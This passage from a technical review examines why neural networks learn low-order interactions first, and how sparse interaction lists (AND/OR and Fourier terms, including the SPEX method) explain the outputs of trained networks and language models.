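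In this theory, a simple solution is one that needs few units. A single neuron can take every pixel of an image as input, so a one-unit solution may depend on all the inputs at once. The theory explains why learning happens in stages. It also supports the claim that low-order interactions are learned first, but only if the early units compute low-order functions.

### Deeper networks

Zhang, Saxe and Latham analyze the timing of the stages only in two-layer networks. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) calculates how long the first plateau lasts in deep networks with smooth activation functions. When its weights are near zero, such a network is almost linear, so it can respond only to correlations between the target and individual inputs. The plateau's duration is proportional to 1/Γ, where Γ is the length of the vector of these correlations, the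 average of y times the inputs.

The plateau's length also depends on r, the number of layers whose weights start at a small scale ε. It grows with log(1/ε) if r is two and with ε^−(r−2) if r is three or more. With ε at 0.01, this second factor is 100 when three layers start small and 10,000 when four do. The predictions matched measured times for MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, including when the targets came from the image labels.

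For the staircase target z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃, Γ is 1, because z₁ is the only single input that correlates with the target. For z₁z₂z₃ alone, Γ is 0, and the theory gives no escape time. This result extends the first part of the gradient explanation to deep networks. But Rawal and DeWeese show that if several features of the target correlate with the inputs, their linear parts grow together as one direction. The first drop in the loss can therefore come from learning parts of many terms instead of one.

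Many networks use the activation function ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and isn't smooth at zero. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) shows that in the direction in which such networks leave the first saddle fastest, the weights of the deeper layers are close to rank one, meaning that each layer passes on mostly a single combination of its inputs. The early layers can be more complex. A six-layer network trained on MNIST had two plateaus. One combination dominated every layer after the first, and a second became prominent towards the end of training. Bantzis and colleagues conjecture that later drops add further combinations, but their proofs cover only the first escape.

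Depth also allows a network to build large terms from smaller ones. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (Ren, Wang and Lee, 2026) studies targets that contain products of two inputs, four inputs, eight inputs and so on. With 16 inputs, one layer learns eight products of two, the next multiplies these in pairs to form four products of four, and two more layers reach the product of all 16. The paper proves that a network whose depth grows with the logarithm of d can learn such targets efficiently. It also proves that no network of fixed depth can closely approximate some of them, under limits on its width, weights and activation functions. Unlike the 2022 theorem, this result allows the number of relevant inputs to grow with d. However, the training method builds the network one layer at a time, so the result does not show that ordinary gradient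 descent would find the same solution.

### Why the last attention layer moves first

Rende and colleagues applied a gradient analysis to the simplified transformers they used to generate text copies. These transformers use factored attention, in which the weights between positions are the same for every text. In their experiment with four-token couplings, the three layers started to change in reverse order. Changes in the last layer brought the loss to its first plateau, at the two-token level, and changes in the middle layer helped bring it to the second, at the three-token level. The first layer changed only near the end.

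To explain this, they studied two layers that predict a hidden token x₀ from the others. With B for the last layer's weights and A for the first layer's, the prediction is

Σ Bⱼxⱼ + Σ Bⱼλⱼ², where λⱼ = Σ Aⱼₖxₖ.

The first sum exists because a skip connection passes the tokens directly to the last layer. If all the weights start at zero, the gradient for Bⱼ is the average of x₀xⱼ, a pairwise correlation, so the last layer starts to learn immediately. The gradient for A contains B and λ as factors, and λ is zero as long as A is zero. The first layer therefore stays at zero while the last layer converges to the best prediction from pairwise correlations.

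Whether the first layer ever moves depends on what happens after a small disturbance. With only one visible token, x₁, the first layer's single weight A changes at the rate

2AB · (average of x₀x₁² − B · average of x₁³).

Both averages are third-order correlations. Suppose x₁ is Gaussian with variance 1, and x₀ = 0.5x₁ + 0.2(x₁² − 1). The last layer settles at B = 0.5, the first average is 0.4 and the second is 0. A small A then grows at a rate of 0.4 times its size, so zero is an unstable resting point and the first layer starts to learn. If all the tokens are jointly Gaussian, both averages are zero, and a slight penalty on large weights then keeps the first layer at zero permanently.

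The sign matters too. If the 0.2 in the example becomes −0.2, the rate is −0.4 and the disturbance dies out, even though the data still contain third-order structure. Third-order correlations are therefore necessary to start the first layer moving in this way, but not sufficient.

The derivation simplifies the problem by assuming that each token is a single number, the loss is the squared error, the model always predicts the first position, and the weights start at exactly zero. For longer sequences, Rende and colleagues check only disturbances in which each position's weight on itself changes by the same amount. They do not calculate how long each stage lasts. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) reports a similar delay for attention whose weights depend on the input. When training starts from small weights, the query and key weights, which determine what each token attends to, stay near zero in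 the first stage, while other weights quickly align along one direction.

### A series in the moments of the data

Belrose and colleagues motivate the distributional simplicity bias with a Taylor series, which expresses a function through its derivatives at one point. If L(x) is the loss on an input x with mean μ, the average loss for a single input variable is

L(μ) + L″(μ)/2 · average of (x − μ)² + L‴(μ)/6 · average of (x − μ)³ + …

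With many variables, the series also contains averages of their products. If only the first few terms matter, the loss depends only on low-order statistics of the data.

For inputs between 0 and 1, higher-order moments are smaller but more numerous, and Belrose and colleagues expect these two effects to roughly cancel. Each term is also divided by the factorial of its order, which is 2 at order two, 120 at order five and 3,628,800 at order ten. High-order terms should therefore contribute little before training. As the network learns, its derivatives adapt to the data and these terms grow. Belrose and colleagues suppose that lower-order terms grow first, partly because they make up more of the initial loss and gradient descent would reduce them first.

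They present this as a plausibility argument and do not prove that the terms grow in order. They assume that the initial derivatives are "reasonably well-behaved" and so do not cancel the effect of the factorials. The series does not exist for ReLU, which has a kink at zero. They point out that smooth functions can approximate ReLU arbitrarily closely, but closer approximations have larger high-order derivatives near the kink, which makes the assumption about derivatives less plausible. The argument also doesn't predict how long each term takes to learn or explain why a missing low-order term would delay a high-order one.

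### Where the noise and gradient accounts disagree

In the regression behind the noise account, the best weights are a linear function of the target, so adding simple terms to the target at a given noise level doesn't change how much of a complex term the network expresses. In the leap theory, simple terms speed up the learning of a complex one, but only if they contain the same variables.

An experiment could separate the two accounts by training identical networks on three targets, each with 100 independent, balanced inputs:

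| Target | Leap | Predicted steps to learn z₁z₂z₃z₄ |
|---|---|---|
| z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 4 | about 1,000,000 |
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 1 | about 100 |
| z₅ + z₅z₆ + z₅z₆z₇ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 4 | about 1,000,000 |

At each checkpoint, the researcher would measure the network's weight on z₁z₂z₃z₄ by averaging the output times that product over new random inputs. The third target is the important control because, under the noise account, any simple terms could help the network clean up its early layers, so that the noise falls faster. The second and third targets contain simple terms of the same number, degree and size, so this should help both equally. If the network learns the four-way product much sooner in the second target than in the third, the shared variables must be responsible.

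The accounts also differ on the shape of the loss curve and the role of irrelevant inputs. Under the noise account, the terms should grow smoothly if the noise falls smoothly, whereas the gradient account predicts plateaus when the initial weights are small and the leaps are large. Under the gradient account, doubling the number of irrelevant inputs should also make a leap of three take about four times as long. Irrelevant inputs have no direct effect in the version of the noise account where the network misreads each input independently.

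The theorems and the run with 100 inputs favour the gradient account for artificial targets like these. It is less clear how far the account explains learning from photographs. Ricci and colleagues found that wave amplitudes in photographs speed up learning from phases even when the amplitudes are uninformative. The leap theory cannot explain this effect, because its inputs are independent and only terms of the target can speed up learning. Explaining it requires a theory of how correlations among the inputs change the gradient.

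## When low-order-first weakens or fails

Deng and colleagues report that networks represent the joint effect of a pair of input variables strongly when almost none or almost all of the other variables are present, and weakly in between. They call this dip the interaction bottleneck. It concerns context size, meaning how many other variables are present, and not order, although it seems to contradict the finding that networks favour low orders.

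### The interaction bottleneck

For a pair of variables i and j and a context S of other variables that are present, the joint effect is

Δv(i, j, S) = v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S).

Deng and colleagues average this over all contexts with m members. To get the strength at context size m, they take the absolute value of that average, average it over many pairs and inputs, and divide by the mean across context sizes. The curve is typically U-shaped, high when m is below about a tenth of all variables or above nine tenths, and lowest near half.

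The first version of the work, from 2022, covered only convolutional image networks and small networks for tabular data. The 2025 version adds transformers for images and text and five networks for three-dimensional shapes. The U appears in all of them by epoch 10 and persists to the end of training.

Their explanation is the number of possible contexts, C(n−2, m). With ten variables there is one context of size zero, 70 of size four and one of size eight. They prove that the part of each parameter update that comes from pair effects at size m is proportional to

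(n − m − 1) / √C(n−2, m).

The proof assumes that the gradients from different contexts average to zero, so they mostly cancel when there are many contexts. For ten variables, the formula gives 9 at size zero, 0.6 at size four and 1 at size eight. To match the measured curves, Deng and colleagues replace n, the number of variables, with a much smaller effective number, which gives them some freedom to fit the theory to the data.

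The same cancellation affects the measurement itself. If the outputs on masked inputs were unrelated random numbers, the joint effect would be equally large in every context, but its average over 70 contexts would be only about an eighth as large as a single effect. Random outputs would therefore produce both the U and the spindle. Averaging the absolute value of Δv would keep positive and negative effects from cancelling, and would show whether pair effects are weak at middle sizes or only vary in sign.

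Context size is a poor guide to order, as some simple functions show. The table gives the size of the pair's effect among ten variables when both of the pair's variables are in the set.

| Function | No others present | Four present | All eight present |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND of two | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AND of three | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| AND of six | 0 | 0.01 | 1 |
| OR of three | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| OR of ten | 1 | 0 | 0 |

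We cannot infer a term's order from whether its effect is strong in large or small contexts. An AND of two variables has the same effect at every context size, while an OR of all ten variables has an effect only when the context is empty. The bottleneck is therefore compatible with the two-phase pattern, but it does suggest that networks use more than two-variable ANDs, which alone would give a flat curve.

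### Training networks to favour one context size

Deng and colleagues also changed the curve deliberately, using two added losses. Both losses use the difference between the network's output on a masked input and its rescaled output on a smaller part of the same input. This difference depends mainly on pair effects in a chosen range of context sizes. One loss trains the network to classify correctly from this difference alone, and the other trains it to make uncertain predictions from it.

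| Training | Training loss (AlexNet, CIFAR-10) | Gap between test and training loss | Accuracy under attack (census data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large contexts suppressed | 0.093 | 0.384 | 42.4% |
| Ordinary | 0.004 | 0.580 | 38.2% |
| Small contexts suppressed | 0.004 | 0.761 | 7.3% |

Suppressing large contexts made the network fit the data less closely, narrowed the generalisation gap and slightly improved resistance to adversarial attacks. Suppressing small contexts widened the gap and reduced robustness. Robustness fell dramatically on the census data but less on a second tabular data set, where accuracy under attack dropped from 27% to 22%. The networks without small-context effects relied more on an image's overall layout. They did much better when only its edges were missing than when random patches were.

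Deng and colleagues conclude that large-context effects improve fitting, but in the image experiments these networks fitted no better than ordinary ones. The advantage in generalisation may not reflect fewer mistakes, since the tabular networks ended with similar test accuracies. A loss that rewards uncertainty makes a network less confident, which lowers its loss on its mistakes even if it makes just as many.

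### Parities, where nothing simple helps

Parity has no simpler terms for a network to learn first, so its leap complexity equals its degree. In *Sometimes less is more* (October 2026), Alasdair Paren compared how a small GPT-style transformer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) learn parities. In an MLP, every unit feeds into every unit of the next layer. Each label was the parity of a hidden half of the d input bits, and in some experiments Paren flipped a share of the labels.

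With correct labels and 8,000 training examples, both networks reliably learned parities with d up to 16. Increasing the data to 80,000 examples raised the MLP's limit to 22. The transformer got worse with more data when the number of training steps stayed at 10,000. At d = 18 and 80,000 examples, its accuracy was only 51% even on the training set. When every batch contained new examples, it failed for all d above 10.

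Much of this was due to too little training. When Paren increased the steps in proportion to the data, the transformer's limit rose from 14 bits with 2,400 examples to 20 with 240,000. But at d = 22, it still fitted 24,000 examples better than 240,000 (90% against 77%), even though it trained for ten times as many steps on the larger set. Its accuracy on new examples was higher with the larger set, so the extra data slowed the fitting without making the learned function worse.

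The comparison reversed when some training labels were wrong. The MLP often memorised the wrong labels, while the transformer still tended to find the parity. Averaged over data sizes, the transformer was less sensitive than the MLP to label noise but more sensitive to the size of the parity.

Paren did not match the two networks in size or training setup, so architecture may not be the only cause. The transformer had about 35 times as many parameters at the same width setting. It also used weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and dropout (randomly switching off units during training), which discourage memorising. The MLP used neither. The transformer's learning rate was a third of the MLP's, which could explain some of its slow fitting. Training both networks with the same regularisation, and tuning the learning rate for each, would show how much of the difference remains.

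### Noise in the inputs

Noise in the inputs changes which function predicts best. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) computed each label from the clean input, then flipped each input bit with probability p. They tested whether a network trained on this data had learned the original function.

Suppose a learner must predict the AND of three balanced bits, but sees each bit flipped independently with probability p = 0.25. When all three bits appear to be on, the chance that they really were is 0.75³, or 42%. Always answering "off" is right 87.5% of the time, while applying the AND to the noisy bits is right only 85.5% of the time. A learner that minimises its error should therefore ignore all three bits, whether or not it has a simplicity bias.

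Parity and majority votes among an odd number of bits are exceptions, because the original function is still the best predictor on noisy inputs. Transformers did well on both, and on majority votes the median of 300 transformers beat the best of 300 LSTMs, an older type of network that reads its input one item at a time. On 3,200 random functions of five to eight bits, transformers usually reached nearly the best possible accuracy on noisy data but failed to recover the original function.

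To separate the network's bias from the effect of the noise, Peters and colleagues built a function for which a simpler function predicts the noisy data about equally well. They measured simplicity by sensitivity, the number of single-bit changes to an input that flip the output, averaged over all inputs. The transformers learned the simpler function. When the researchers added a reward for sensitivity, some transformers learned the original function, but only within a narrow range of reward strengths. LSTMs also failed to learn the original function and memorised the training data instead. This is good evidence that transformers are biased towards low sensitivity when two solutions fit almost equally well, although the experiment used artificial bits and more noise than natural data may contain.

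### Changing the activation function or the optimiser

The preference for simple functions depends partly on the activation function. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) learned the activation function's shape from data. They defined it as a line through about 50 adjustable points, trained a network with it, and moved the points to improve accuracy on held-out data. They then repeated the process with newly initialised networks. They measured complexity by adding up how much a network's output rises and falls along a straight line between two training examples.

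The adjusted activation functions improved little on ReLU for image classification. Starting from ReLU, the search arrived at a smooth curve much like the widely used GELU. More complex functions helped on other tasks. They closed the gap between plain networks and decision trees on 16 tabular data sets, and networks using them learned modular addition about ten times faster. Teney and colleagues conclude that the simplicity bias comes from the architecture and is not an unavoidable effect of gradient descent.

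Their results also separate two ideas that "simplicity bias" often combines: that networks learn simpler functions first, and that they end training with simple functions. In the tabular networks they examined, changing the activation function changed how complex the final function was, but complexity rose steadily during training with every activation function, including those that led to the most complex final functions.

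The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, can affect the order in which a network learns terms. An update to a table of weights combines independent directions, each with its own strength. Gradient descent moves furthest in the strongest direction, while Muon, a newer optimiser that DeepSeek used for its V4 model, gives all the directions about the same strength.

*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analyses a simplified version of the Muon optimizer in two-layer linear networks. Gradient descent learns a pattern of strength s in time proportional to 1/s, while simplified Muon takes time proportional to √s. If two patterns have strengths 4 and 1, gradient descent takes four times as long to learn the weaker one as the stronger one. Simplified Muon learns both at the same speed and finishes the weaker one in half the time it takes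 to finish the stronger one. It also avoids the saddles that separate the stages of learning.

They tested the consequences on small tasks. In one, a transformer learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. When trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard version that uses small batches of examples, it also handled unseen steps of −2. The Muon-trained transformer handled them poorly. In another task, each handwritten digit came with a bright pixel whose position indicated the answer. When the pixel was faint, SGD relied on the digit's shape for longer than Muon did. When the pixel was bright, SGD relied on it more than Muon did, and Muon performed better. Gradient descent therefore learns the strongest pattern first, which need not be the one a person would call simple.

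Adam, long the default optimiser for large networks, also differs from gradient descent. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) proves that on one artificial task, gradient descent finds a straight boundary between the categories, while Adam finds a curved one closer to the optimal boundary. But EleutherAI trained the Pythia models with Adam, and they learned single-word frequencies first, so Adam evidently does not remove the order of learning in text. Dragutinović and colleagues did not measure AND or OR interactions, so it is unclear whether Muon changes the order in which those appear.

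### When a complex feature is worth its cost

The amount of training data also affects which features a network uses. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a way to describe the labels in as few bits as possible. The total cost of a rule is

(bits to describe the rule) + N × (average bits per label that the rule leaves unexplained),

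where N is the number of training examples. A complex rule costs more at the start but can save bits on every example. Suppose a rule based on colour costs 100 bits and leaves 0.5 bits per label, while a rule based on shape costs 2,000 bits and leaves 0.1. The shape rule becomes cheaper at N = 1,900/0.4 = 4,750 examples.

To estimate how hard a rule is to learn, the researchers trained networks on data in which only one feature predicted the label. They increased the number of training examples and summed the extra loss on new ones until the networks had mastered the rule. They then trained other networks on digits that also had informative colours and small watermarks, and found the data size at which these networks switched from one feature to another. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. When colour was less reliable, networks switched to shape with less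 data, and when there were more watermark patterns to memorise, they needed more data to switch to watermarks.

The networks used the digit's shape most when trained on an intermediate amount of data. With more data, they switched to the watermarks, which predicted the training labels better but would mislead in a new setting, so more data did not always make the networks more reliable.

The account predicts when a network will switch but does not explain why a feature is hard to learn, because Marty and colleagues measure difficulty by how slowly similar networks learn the feature. They also compare separate networks trained on different amounts of data, so predicting what one network learns from one epoch to the next would require a further assumption.

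### Networks that use only the simplest feature

In the most extreme cases, a network never moves on from its first solution. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built data in which several features each predict the label perfectly. They measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the categories using that feature alone. A simple feature needs one piece, while a five-slab feature needs four because it alternates between the categories in five bands.

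One experiment tested which features trained networks used by shuffling features among the test examples. Shuffling the simple feature reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex ones together had no effect on accuracy, even when there were 249 of them. Other networks were trained on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in one half and a photograph of a car or truck in the other. They ignored the photographs, although one of the networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on photographs alone.

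Order alone does not account for this, since each artificial feature is originally a single number. The gradient does, at least for the three-band feature in their proof. One category lies in the middle band and the other on both sides of it, so the feature has no correlation with the label, and a network with small starting weights gets almost no signal from it. (The researchers also rotated the data in their experiments, which spread every feature across all the inputs.)

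In an experiment by Shah and colleagues, networks ignored complex features even when the simple one was less reliable. The data combined a simple feature that allows 95% accuracy with seven-band features that allow 100%, and the networks reached only about 95% on new data. The compression account suggests that this happened because the simple feature leaves only a tenth of the labels undetermined, so a perfect feature saves just 0.1 bits per example. If a network needs M examples to learn the complex feature alone and guesses until then, learning the feature takes about M bits, and the savings exceed that only after roughly 10M examples. The training set was large enough for networks to learn the complex features alone, but it may have been too small for them to switch from the simple feature. Repeating the experiment with far more data would test this.

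*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) describes two later explanations of the results. The first is gradient starvation, in which a feature that strongly predicts the label weakens the network's response to other features. The second is that simple solutions occupy a larger volume of parameter space. In an example from Shah and colleagues, the simple solution's volume is about a million times that of the complex one.

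Later researchers also found ways to make networks use the complex half of such images. Teney and colleagues did this by adjusting the activation function, although with enough training the network went back to relying mainly on the digits. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) trains networks one after another and stops each new one from using the strongest directions that earlier networks used. This worked on the two-part images but not on harder tasks. A related method, which penalises networks for being similar, improved groups of larger image classifiers but not groups of language models. The bias Shah and colleagues found can therefore be avoided in some cases, but no general method removes it.

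### A bias in the network or in the data

These results show that networks favour some patterns for reasons other than frequency. Biderman and colleagues suggest that networks may only favour frequent patterns, which tend to be simple in natural data. But in the two-part images, the digit and the photograph appear equally often, and networks still favour the digit. Frequency also cannot explain why the same data lead to different solutions when only the activation function or the optimiser changes.

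But the data determine how much those preferences matter. In Belrose and colleagues' tests on images of house numbers, for example, networks showed no sign of relying on average pixel values early on. ReLU networks may also suit image classification so well partly because, as Teney and colleagues point out, researchers developed these designs largely by trying them on images.

A direct test would make the simple pattern weak and the complex one strong. Paren came close with data that had five small parities, each agreeing with the label 60% of the time, and a larger one that always agreed. Despite this perfect agreement, both the MLP and the transformer failed to learn the larger parity from 8,000 examples once it had 14 bits, and usually failed once it had ten. They fitted the training set almost perfectly, so they must have memorised much of it. With unlimited new examples, the MLP did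 better, while the transformer often did worse.

The equivalent experiment on natural data would be to add two invented rules to a language model's training text, a common one that links five tokens and a rare one that links two. If frequency determines which rule the model learns first, it should learn the five-token rule before the two-token rule.

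## When a few interactions reproduce a network's output

The bias towards low-order interactions also matters for explaining a trained network, because there are far fewer small sets of inputs than large ones. A hundred input variables form about 10³⁰ non-empty sets, too many for a computer to check, but only 166,750 of them have three members or fewer. If the network relies mostly on low-order interactions, a computer can feasibly find them, and the list of those it uses may be short enough to read.

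A full list of interactions reproduces any function, so reproducing a network's output is not enough to make the list a good explanation. The list is more convincing if it has two properties that a table of random numbers would lack. The first is sparsity, meaning that a few interactions account for nearly all of the output. The second is that the same interactions appear for other inputs and in other networks trained for the same task.

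### The sparsity theorem

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, give three conditions under which a network has few salient AND interactions. Let ū(m) be the network's average output when m randomly chosen variables are visible, minus its output on the fully masked input. The conditions are:

1. No interaction has an order above some limit M.
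2. On average, showing more variables never lowers the output, so ū(m) does not fall as m rises.
3. The output does not collapse when variables are masked. For some constant p, ū(m′) is at least (m′/m)^p · ū(m) whenever m′ is smaller than m.

If p is 1.5, for example, showing half of the variables must produce at least 35% of the full response, and showing one variable out of ten must produce at least 3%.

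These conditions restrict the interactions because a set of k variables contributes only when all k are visible. Among all selections of m variables out of n, this happens in a fraction C(m, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If A_k is the sum of all interactions of order k, then

ū(m) = Σ A_k · C(m, k) / C(n, k), summed over all orders k.

From this, Ren and colleagues derive that A_k grows roughly like n^(p+δ), where δ is a correction. The bound on δ depends on the network and becomes loose if the contributions of different orders nearly cancel.

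A sum can be small even when its terms are large, so the last step takes cancellation into account. Let η_k be the share of the strength at order k that remains after positive and negative interactions cancel. The number of interactions at least as large as a threshold τ is then at most

|A_k| / (τ · η_k).

Suppose the interactions of order five sum to 3, and that this is a quarter of the sum of their absolute values because positive and negative terms partly cancel. The absolute values then sum to 12, so at most 24 of these interactions can have an absolute value of 0.5 or more. If the net sum is only 1% of the absolute sum, the limit rises to 600. That is no restriction for ten variables, which form only 252 sets of five.

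Ren and colleagues tested the theorem on three language models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, using 1,000 sentences and ten words from each. The second condition held for 85% to 90% of the sentences, and p was around 0.9 to 1.5. The models had about 30 to 50 salient interactions per sentence out of 1,024, while the theorem allowed about 180 to 290. Sentences that broke the second condition had more salient interactions, but the average was still only about 43 to 80. The conditions are therefore sufficient for sparsity but not necessary.

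Later papers from the same group quote different exponents for the bound. The table ignores the threshold and shows how much the choice matters.

| Source | Exponent | Value for 10 variables | Value for 100 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues, sparsity theorem (p only, without δ) | 0.9 to 1.5 | 8 to 32 | 63 to 1,000 |
| *Quantifying In-Context Reasoning Effects and Memorization Effects in LLMs* (2024) | 0.9 to 1.2 | 8 to 16 | 63 to 251 |
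| Ren and colleagues, two-phase dynamics | 1.9 to 2.2 | 79 to 158 | 6,310 to 25,119 |

Part of the difference may come from δ, which is in the bound but not in p. Although all of these numbers are tiny compared with 10³⁰, a person could read a list of 63 interactions but not one of 25,000.

### What the guarantee owes to training

The first condition is a form of the simplicity bias. Zhang and colleagues justify it in their 2026 work on fine-tuning by arguing that extremely high-order interactions are usually overfitted patterns that a well-trained network is unlikely to learn. The third condition also requires some simple effects. With one variable visible, ū(1) is the average first-order interaction, so a network whose output did not change until five particular words were present would violate the condition for every p.

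In the experiments, however, Ren and colleagues set M to 9 for inputs of ten variables, so the first condition excluded only the set containing all ten. The low counts must therefore have other causes, such as how the networks respond to partly masked inputs.

Training can weaken the guarantee even if the network still has no interactions of the highest orders. In the fine-tuning experiments, the interactions that emerged late were mostly high-order and largely cancelled each other out. Strong cancellation makes η_k small and loosens the limit on the number of interactions. The theorem is therefore more informative about a network that has learned mainly low-order terms than about one that has gone on to memorise its training examples.

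Ren and colleagues attribute sparsity to the task rather than the architecture, because their proof makes no assumption about architecture. But the proof assumes that the trained network responds smoothly to masking, and architecture can affect that. For instance, Teney and colleagues found that changing only the activation function changed how complex the learned function was.

The researchers also list cases where sparsity fails, including random noise in the output, periodic functions, parity, and an OR of many inputs, such as recognising the sky from any one of several blue patches. They regard parity as untypical of classification. Parity and the OR both need many AND terms, although parity has a short Fourier expansion and the OR can be written as a single OR term.

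### How short the lists are

Counts from other experiments are similar. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) found about 50 salient interactions per input, and Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) report 50 to 150 per prompt for language models in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*.

Tuning the split between AND and OR terms partly explains why the lists are so short. With ten variables, the split has 1,024 adjustable numbers and 2,048 terms. For arbitrary outputs, tuning can usually set about one term to zero for each adjustable number, which would leave about 1,024 nonzero terms. Lists of 50 to 150 terms are much shorter, so tuning alone cannot explain them, although the threshold also shortens the lists by excluding small terms.

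Those hidden terms can matter. If 50 of 1,023 interactions exceed 5% of the largest one, the other 973 could still add up to 48 times its size. A better test is to discard the small terms and check how well the rest predict the output. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* does this for several language models and reports a close match across all masked inputs with only the strongest 3% or 5% of interactions. For a 13-word question like the paper's example, 3% of the 16,384 possible terms is 492 interactions, which is still a long explanation.

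### Transfer across inputs and networks

Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, raised the possibility that interactions are only a mathematical rewriting of the output. To test this, they trained networks on images, three-dimensional shapes and tabular data, and looked for the same interactions in different places.

Within a category, they ranked interactions by how often each was salient and kept the most frequent as a dictionary. A dictionary of 30 to 100 interactions usually covered more than 60% to 80% of the salient interactions in an input. This coverage is less impressive when few interactions are possible. One of their datasets is tic-tac-toe, where the board's nine squares form only 511 nonempty sets, so a dictionary of 100 contains about a fifth of them.

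They then gave the same input to two networks trained for the same task. Between 50% and 95% of one network's salient interactions were also salient in the other, with stronger interactions more likely to be shared. For randomly chosen sets, the overlap was usually below 5%. But random sets are mostly of middle order, while the salient interactions in trained networks tend to be of low order. Drawing 50 sets at random for each network from the 175 smallest would give an overlap of about 29%. The observed overlap is higher, so a shared tendency toward small sets probably does not explain all of it.

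The same interaction also tended to push the network's output in the same direction for different inputs of a category, with an average agreement above 80%. But agreement is high by chance for interactions that are salient in only a few inputs. With two inputs and random signs, the expected agreement is 75%.

Li and Zhang also found conditions under which transfer breaks down. Wrong labels or noisy inputs in training made interactions less consistent across examples. When they coloured all birds blue and all backgrounds red, interactions among several patches made up little of the total interaction strength, since colour alone was enough for the task. Interactions therefore reflect what the network has learned more consistently than a rewriting of arbitrary numbers would.

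A more serious problem is that the list can change even when the network doesn't. In *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024) extracted interactions twice from the same BERT model and the same sentences, starting the search for the sparsest AND–OR split from different values. Both searches produced short lists, but the 100 strongest interactions from each overlapped by only 21%.

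Chen and colleagues concluded that sparsity is not enough, and developed a method that favours interactions shared by several networks. This makes the lists of interactions extracted from different networks more consistent, but some of the overlap comes from the method's preference for shared interactions. To show that networks share interactions independently, one has to extract each network's list without using the others.

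### What current language models share

Lou and colleagues compared pairs of open language models, from BERT-Large to models with about 14 billion parameters, on financial texts and Wikipedia articles. They drew ten meaningful words from each prompt and measured the log odds of a next token that was likely under both models. They counted an interaction as shared if it appeared in both models with the same sign.

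For each prediction, an average of 2 to 22 interactions were shared and 58 to 78 were not, depending on the model. The shared ones were stronger, mostly of lower order, and mostly raised the score of the predicted token. The others largely cancelled each other out. Among the more advanced models, shared interactions contributed 61% to 77% of the prediction score, even when the models came from different families. Older models such as BERT-Large and Falcon-7B shared less.

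These percentages compare sums after positive and negative effects cancel. Suppose the shared interactions add up to 3, and the others have positive effects totaling 10 and negative effects totaling 9. The shared interactions then account for 75% of the net effect (3 out of 4) but only 14% of the total strength (3 out of 22). The models share most of the net effect, even though most of the interactions on each list are specific to one model.

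The researchers also made agreement more likely by picking target tokens that both models ranked highly. Lou and colleagues follow the extraction method of Chen and colleagues. If they tuned the AND–OR splits for both models together, the method itself produced some of the shared interactions. Two separate extractions from one model would show how much overlap to expect when the network is identical.

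### SPEX: finding Fourier terms in long inputs

All the lists above come from about ten variables. SPEX, a method from Kang and colleagues, handles about 1,000 by assuming that a few low-degree Fourier terms make up most of the network's output. A thousand variables form about eight trillion sets of five or fewer, so the method has to find the important sets without checking every one.

It first gives every variable a random eight-bit label, which determines which of 256 masked inputs show the variable. A Fourier transform of the 256 outputs then sorts all the terms into 256 bins. A term's bin number has a 1 in each position where an odd number of its variables' labels have a 1. For example, with two-bit labels, if "never" has the label 01 and "fails" has 11, the pair goes into bin 10.

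If a bin contains only one large term, SPEX can identify its members by repeating the measurement with some variables switched from visible to masked or from masked to visible. The term changes sign if it contains an odd number of the switched variables. Switching one variable at a time would take 1,000 repetitions. SPEX uses an error-correcting code from telecommunications to choose groups of variables to switch together, so that about 50 repetitions identify up to five members, even if noise corrupts some of the signs.

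Two large terms can land in the same bin, so SPEX uses three independent sets of labels. Once it finds a term in one set, it can remove that term's contribution from the other two, which may leave another term alone in its bin. SPEX repeats this until it finds no more terms. For 1,000 variables, it needs about 38,000 masked inputs (3 × 256 × 50).

To test the result, Kang and colleagues predicted the outputs for 10,000 new random masks per input. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. On long inputs, SPEX improved accuracy by up to about 20% over methods that score each variable separately. On short inputs, it was about as accurate as the best methods that check every set of variables up to a given size, but its running time did not increase sharply as the inputs grew.

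This test provides little information about the unmasked input, because random masks of a 1,000-word text nearly always leave between 450 and 550 words visible. A second, more relevant test starts from the full text and removes the few variables that an explanation ranks as most important. SPEX again found more influential variables than the single-variable methods did on long inputs.

SPEX also found groups that people consider meaningful. For a question about a text of 128 sentences, its strongest third-order interaction consisted of exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. In another case, GPT-4o mini was given a modified trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so pulling the lever is pointless. The model answered wrongly 92% of the time. SPEX found that "pulling", "lever" and the two occurrences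 of "trolley" jointly pushed it towards the wrong answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the original problem. Removing or replacing these words in new versions of the puzzle would test this.

### ProxySPEX: using small terms to find larger ones

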